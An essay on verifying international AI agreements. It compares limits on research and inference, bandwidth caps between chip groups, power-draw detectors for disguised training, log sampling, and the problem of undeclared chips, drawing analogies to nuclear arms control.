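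Secrecy probably delayed some countries' nuclear weapons programs, but the lack of fissile material held them back more. If better methods keep reducing the number of chips a capability needs, AI will have no equally strong barrier besides secrecy. Restrictions on research would then be more valuable than they were for nuclear weapons, and their failure would matter more.

The most serious objection to limits on algorithmic research is that nobody could check compliance. The layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for thousands of chips running for months. A handful of researchers can develop a new method on far fewer chips and later test it at full scale inside a declared run. Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose this work because, as with a hidden copy of a model, so few people need to know about it. A ban would therefore restrain a secret state program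 much less than companies that hire openly and publish. It would resemble the pledges of 1991, and governments would have to decide how far to trust such a promise without inspections.

It would also be hard to define what the ban covers. A technique that halves the cost of training a dangerous model usually halves the cost of training a translation program, and companies work on efficiency mainly to save money. The problem Vaynman and Volpe describe with short-range missiles and satellites is worse here, because military and civilian developers can use the same training method. A narrow rule, like the Chinese one on malicious software, is easier to define but does little to slow general progress. To enforce a broad rule, inspectors would have to read researchers' code and correspondence. Baker and colleagues warn that even their more limited form of verification could leak secrets, hinder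 innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

Openness also has safety benefits. Yuyuan Tantian argues that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so publishing weights lets research institutes, small companies and governments look for dangers that otherwise only the developer could study. This is a good argument for letting outsiders examine models but a weaker one for publishing their weights, since outsiders could test a model on its developer's servers, and a developer who learns of a danger after release can't withdraw the weights.

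Scher and Thiergart suggest another approach for when AI systems do much of the intellectual work. Countries could agree to build models that refuse to help violate an international agreement, including one on research. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the models of the time, after a few years of development, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A state could cheat by training a model without the restriction, so inspectors would still have to identify which model was running. But research done by AI has to run on chips, which inspectors can find and count, whereas research done by a few people with a whiteboard leaves almost nothing to inspect.

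## Computing power for running models

Inspectors who count a country's chips learn how much computing power it has, but not how it uses that power. The chips that train a model can also be used for inference, which means running the finished model. Rules on AI have so far dealt with training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares a non-binding British code with the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a serious risk, and a revoked American order that required reports above 10^26. None of the three puts any obligation on inference.

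### What a training limit leaves free

Suppose a country's hardware sustains 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 250,000 chips like those in the earlier training example. It completes a training run of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The finished model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses the standard rule that a token takes two operations for every weight the model applies to it. A model that applies a trillion weights needs 2 × 10^12 operations a token, so the same hardware can produce

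10^20 / (2 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^7

tokens a second. People read about five tokens a second, so this is equivalent to 10 million copies of the model, each writing as fast as a person reads.

The real number of copies would be lower, because chips that write one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for memory. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) notes that chips process existing text three to five times faster than they write new text. Even a fivefold slowdown would leave 2 million copies. In a year the hardware performs about 3.2 × 10^27 operations, and a limit on the size of training runs would cover only 12 days of that work.

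A model's abilities are not fixed when its training ends, because current models often do better when they work through a problem at length before answering. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) estimates that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute would still be well below both the European and the former American thresholds.

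The rule is rough. Extra inference helps most on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and when Ord wrote, many methods stopped improving well before such large multiples. Extra inference also reduces the number of copies that can run at once, from 10 million to 100,000 if each copy reasons a hundred times longer.

Developers can also put many copies to work on one problem. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and the proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, found the proof in 88 hours. One agent would need about a century of continuous work to match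 that. If each agent wrote at reading speed, the team would occupy a thousandth of the hardware in the example. Agents can work much faster than that, so the true share would probably be larger, but a limit on training would not cover this use at any size.

Inference can also produce data for the next training run. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games against itself, running its model thousands of times to search for good moves. DeepMind then trained the next version to predict what the search had found. Ord thinks developers of language models could gain a great deal from similar methods. Treaty drafters would have to decide whether generating such data counts as training, since an operator could otherwise do much of the work of training and call it inference.

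### Limiting the traffic between chips

Like short-range missile launchers, which can fire nuclear or conventional warheads, AI chips have two uses: training models and running them, known as inference. Even a perfect count of chips would therefore not show how many were training models. An operator can switch a chip between the two uses by loading different software, while a launcher crew has to fetch a different warhead. But a parked launcher gives no sign of its role, whereas a working chip's power use and data traffic differ between training and inference.

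Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging adjustments to its weights, while chips that run a model for users only take in questions and send out answers. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

One example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, the adjustments for one training step come to about 810 GB. A group finishes a step every 6.2 seconds, so it would have to send 131 GB a second and receive as much. When the same group runs the model, it takes in about 40,000 tokens a second at 17 bits each, or 85 KB a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as running the model.

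Newer training methods narrow this gap by sending less data, less often. Scher and Thiergart allow for a hundredfold reduction in both the amount and the frequency, which cuts training traffic to 13.1 MB a second. They suggest a limit of 125 KB a second, which is enough for text but would slow training about a hundredfold even with these methods. Inspectors could enforce the limit with ordinary network equipment and cameras, without reading any code.

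The limit would inconvenience honest operators. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so they would need a switch that allows occasional fast transfers, for example every 48 hours. Services that handle images or video might not fit under the limit at all. The figures come from a calculation, not an experiment, and Scher and Thiergart call them illustrative.

The main weakness is that training methods keep reducing the traffic needed between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a warning that limits of this kind are "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the traffic. Scher and Thiergart had already allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction, so this saving alone would not defeat their limit, but a further hundredfold reduction beyond their allowance would. Their calculation also leaves out lower-traffic ways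 of dividing a model between groups of chips. A government that left the agreement could also easily undo the limit by changing the network equipment to reconnect its chips, much as it could load stored warheads back onto missiles.

### Recognizing training by its power draw

After each pass through the model during training, the chip must also calculate how to adjust the weights. This takes about twice as many operations as the pass itself and shows up in the chip's power use. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought many such signals would be easy to fake, since a state could disguise its training if it accepted a slower pace. Three studies from 2026 tested how well detectors can identify disguised training.

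*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) used an external probe to record the power draw of one H200, a data-center chip made by Nvidia, while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) relied on nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used an external probe, but trained a detector only on permitted work. The detector flagged anything that looked different, without anyone having to guess how a cheater might disguise training.

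| Study | Hardware | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo | One chip, 930 five-second recordings | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% caught for three of four disguises |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip, about 117 chip-hours | 98.2% classified correctly, 3.06% false alarms | 95.2% caught on average for most unfamiliar disguises, 43 to 87% for the hardest cases |
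| Kimpson | One chip, 23.4 hours | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes caught, typically within 3 seconds |

Kimpson reports that Gargiulo's detector caught only 48 to 88 percent of training under the fourth disguise, although a second test raised this to at least 98 percent.

Even these small error rates would produce many false alarms in a large data center. If 3.06 percent of 250,000 compliant chips set off an alarm, inspectors would have 7,650 chips to investigate. If each chip set off an alarm every 8.8 hours, there would be about 28,000 alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving alike, since a large training run needs thousands at once. Rahman and Tajdari found some support for this in tests on groups of up to eight chips, where their detector caught at least 99.6 percent of the training that was spread across several.

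Built-in readings are useful only if the operator cannot alter them, which would require tamper-proof hardware. An external probe avoids that problem, but Kimpson's detector depends on a recording of permitted work made on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the detector would treat training as permitted work. In one of Kimpson's tests, contaminating about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm level completely hid one kind of training, without causing extra alarms that would have revealed the problem. Inspectors can test a detector on known training work, but this did not expose every kind of contamination.

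Warhead templates have the same weakness, so inspectors would want to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile without warning. For chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors read the code while they make the recording. This would happen only once, but it would expose some of the most sensitive information a developer has.

Kimpson's results are the most encouraging of the three, but they come from a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than in the trillion-weight example. The simulated operator also did not adapt its disguises to the detector, whereas a state would. Even a perfect detector of this kind would only separate training from inference, so it could not distinguish a chatbot from a team of agents designing a weapon.

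### Recomputing a sample of the declared work

An operator could also log every input and output of its models. Inspectors would pick entries at random, run the same model on the same input and check whether the output matched the log.

Rerunning a model to check an operator's work is difficult because the answers can differ even when the operator is honest. Chips round off their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this by fixing the random numbers a model uses to choose its words, after which more than 98 percent of tokens matched. Within 300 tokens, they could detect an operator who had substituted a less precise version of the model, with its weights rounded to four bits each. Checking takes less computation than the original work because the inspectors' chips process the finished text all at once. But when those chips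 were of a different type from the operator's, the method missed some of the smallest changes.

Cankaya found that the rounding is predictable if the operator records the type of chip, the software versions, the exact weights, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. A program on ordinary processors then reproduced a small model's calculations down to the last bit. So far this works only for inference on Nvidia chips, and some models with heavily rounded weights remain unpredictable.

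The number of checks needed follows the same formula as for a list of warheads. If 0.1 percent of the entries are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. Cankaya estimates that these checks would take tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the operator's data center.

Random checks of the log can expose a large hidden training run inside a declared data center, provided the run leaves false entries. The operator in the example would have to divert 3.2 percent of its capacity to complete 10^26 operations within a year. If it hid this by falsifying 3.2 percent of the log, 100 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding a false entry.

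Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that sampling also requires a log the operator cannot rewrite later and a selection of entries the operator cannot predict. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device to secure the log in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. One would sit on each cable leaving a data center and compute digests of the traffic. The operator would keep the data and have to produce the data matching any digest that inspectors chose. Optical splitters would let the operator confirm that inspectors received only digests.

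Nobody has built the device, though its designers think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. It would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but would not prevent the work itself. It would therefore protect better against theft of a model, which is a large file, than against hidden research, since the answer to a research question may fit in a few sentences. Cankaya and colleagues concede that stopping every small leak is probably impossible.

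### Work and chips that nobody declared

Sampling an operator's log cannot reveal work that was never logged. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a remedy in which the operator produces a verifiable receipt for every job and shows that the receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to estimate what the total should be.

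Analysts use the same kind of accounting for plutonium and uranium, and it has the same problem with errors. In the example, one training run of 10^26 operations is 3.2 percent of a year's capacity, so the accounts would have to be accurate to about 3 percent to rule one out. South Africa's uranium accounts had an uncertainty of about 5 percent even with full cooperation. Chips never reach their theoretical maximum speed, and how close they come depends on the job. Baker and colleagues list predicting this as an unsolved problem.

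The accounts would also cover only the chips that inspectors know about. A hidden data center would be like an undeclared warhead depot, and chips can be scattered to make them harder to find. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that training is harder to detect and shut down when it is spread across several large clusters or run on hardware from many separate contributors, but they think export controls on chips would still help. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, but it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the leading developers.

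Inference is much easier to scatter, because groups of chips running separate copies of a model do not need to communicate with one another. The 250,000 chips in the example could be split among about 1,950 rooms, with 128 chips in each. If each group handled as much text as the one in Scher and Thiergart's calculation, its traffic would fit easily on a home internet connection.

If the country hid 1 percent of its chips, or 2,500, they would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. But they could run up to 100,000 instances of a model copied from a declared site from the first day, each generating text at reading speed. The hidden chips are therefore a much bigger problem for a limit on inference than for a limit on training.

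Hidden copies of a model, like hidden warheads, matter more when other countries have fewer. Hiding 100,000 copies would add 1 percent to a declared total of 10 million, but 50 percent if an agreement limited each country to 200,000.

Some inference needs no data center. Ansari points out that developers can now compress capable models to run on consumer hardware, where cloud companies cannot monitor them.

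### Whether to limit inference at all

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would allow inference, and the economic case for this is strong. Scher and Thiergart note that AI chips may support critical services, so shutting them down could be very costly. According to Cankaya, OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests on to many models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day.

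Ord also objects to inference thresholds in principle. A training threshold separates models that might be dangerous from those that are not, while an inference threshold would depend on how people used a model, which is harder to define and check. Ord suggests a possible compromise that would still base the rule on the model. It would cover all models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models above a lower line, such as 10^24, if developers had trained them to benefit from heavy inference. Ord admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

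Ansari argues that thresholds for training are necessary but not sufficient, and that inference needs its own rules. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for monitoring, checking or restricting inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but rated none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. They would work best on companies under domestic law, where an international agreement is least needed. Monitoring individual requests would also expose what people ask.

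A cap on a country's total inference would be a poor way to stop dangerous projects. A team of 10,000 AI agents might need only a small fraction of the national total, so a government could reduce ordinary customers' usage and keep the team running. Limiting the team itself would require inspectors to know what the agents were working on.

Physical limits on inference look easiest to verify. Scher and Thiergart mention that slow connections between very small groups of chips would prevent efficient use of the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, does not fit at full precision on a server with eight H100s, the chips Meta used to train it. Inspectors could check the wiring without looking at anyone's requests. But the rule would affect a hospital as much as a weapons laboratory, and it would lose its effect as smaller models improved.

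Reporting would cost much less. Operators could declare their total capacity, how much of it runs models, and any single project that uses more than a set share. Few customers would be large enough to appear in these reports. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to verify their large customers' identities, as banks do, but notes that this is harder for inference, which involves huge numbers of small automated requests. A customer could avoid being reported by splitting a project among many accounts, and a government could omit its own projects.

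Having governments report how much computing power they use to run models is the most reasonable place to start. Reporting restricts nobody's use, and inspectors could check the declared totals with power meters and random samples once those methods are more mature. It would also give governments the baseline that a future cap on inference would need and that Russia's 2020 offer of a warhead freeze lacked.
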